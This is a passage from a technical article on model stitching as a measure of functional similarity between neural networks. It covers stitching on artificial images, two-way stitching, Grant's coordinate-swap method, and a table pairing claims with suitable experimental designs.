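The replacement barely changes the activations that enter the map, but it can completely change the target. If the end model ignores the same details as the front model, its outputs for the artificial image will be about the same as for the original. If not, its outputs will be unrelated to the original image, and the map will learn to reproduce the wrong answers. This method can't help training with true labels, because the activations barely change and the labels stay the same.

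In one test, the front model was trained on CIFAR-10 images with colored pixels that revealed the class, and the end model was trained on ordinary images. Ordinary stitching found high similarity in the deep layers with every objective. With the artificial images, similarity quickly fell to chance for all the objectives that use the end model's outputs or activations. Similarity also fell more sharply for front models that were less like the end model. From most to least alike, these were an identical network, one trained from another seed, one trained by SimCLR, and the one that relied on colored pixels.

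The team also added colored pixels, which neither network had seen, to the map's training images. In ordinary stitching, the map learned to use them, so even a small affine map can pick up cues that neither frozen network learned to use. Training the map on artificial images greatly reduced this effect and often nearly eliminated it.

Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that adversarially trained (robust) networks and ordinary networks were functionally similar, based on maps trained with true labels. Using the new test, Athanasiadis and colleagues found that the two kinds were less alike than ordinary stitching suggested, even on unaltered test images. Pairs of robust networks were the most similar. This agrees with the shared-invariance scores from Nanda and colleagues, but the agreement is only partial confirmation because both methods use the same kind of artificial image.

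The results also share a weakness with those scores. Many of the artificial images for ordinary networks probably look like noise, so two networks could treat every real photograph alike and still get a low score. In one case, when a larger vision transformer was stitched to itself, training on the end model's outputs failed to find even the obvious solution of changing nothing. The team acknowledges that they studied only image classifiers and had no independent standard for functional similarity to check the scores against.

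### Testing both directions

A single stitch shows only that the end model can use the front model's representation. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions, divide each stitched accuracy by the end model's own accuracy, and report the lower ratio. Two-way stitching still wouldn't expose clustered noise, because two sets of well-separated clusters can map onto each other.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, uses a stricter two-way test that replaces only part of a representation. It learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information relevant to behavior into a few coordinates. It then copies those coordinates from a source network into a target network:

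$$h_{\text{new}} = Q_t^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_t h_t + D\,Q_s h_s\big)$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_s$ are the target's and source's activations, $Q_t$ and $Q_s$ are the rotations (which may also rescale), and $D$ selects the coordinates to copy. If the copied coordinates carry the relevant information, the target should behave as the source's information implies. Training includes swaps in both directions and within each network, and the score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

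Grant tested this on recurrent networks that had learned to count up to 20 items and then produce the same number of symbols. Ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a two-dimensional map, while the swaps needed about four dimensions. An ordinary stitch replaces the whole representation, so it needs only one suitable activation for each answer and can use parts of the source representation that don't affect the source network's behavior. In a swap, the rest of the target's activity stays in place, so the copied part has to be compatible with it.

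The method also separated recurrent networks from transformers that did the same task with more than 99.99% accuracy. Swapping hidden states between them worked poorly, although CKA may have overestimated their similarity. Earlier research had found that the transformers recompute the count at every step instead of carrying it forward, so the low swap score matches a known difference in how the two kinds of network work.

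In a trial with small DeepSeek language models, swaps worked better between two models fine-tuned to be toxic than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. But swaps between two nontoxic models did not work significantly better than swaps between mixed pairs. Most of the other tests used simple counting tasks, and Grant notes that the method can't guarantee that a swap leaves out all irrelevant activity.

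### Choosing a design for the claim

| Claim | Suitable design | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The front layer contains enough label information for the end model | Map trained on labels, with untrained and self-stitched controls | The information may come from a shortcut |
| Both layers contain equivalent label information | The same test in both directions, reporting the worse result | The networks may use different features of the input |
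| The end model can process the front model's activations as it does its own | Direct matching, with a detector for unfamiliar activations | Later layers may magnify a harmless error |
| Both networks ignore the same changes in the input | Map trained on identically represented inputs, using the end model's outputs or activations | The artificial inputs may not resemble real ones |
| The same internal information controls both networks' behavior | Two-way swaps of selected coordinates | Evidence comes mostly from simple tasks |
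| The front layer lacks information that the end model needs | Repeated failures with several objectives and starting maps | A better map may exist |

When two trained networks have a high CKA score, direct matching in both directions is a sensible first check. It uses no labels, so the map can't simply send each class to a convenient location, and it tests whether the later layers are sensitive to differences that CKA gave little weight. The stitch should go into a hidden layer with several nonlinear layers after it.
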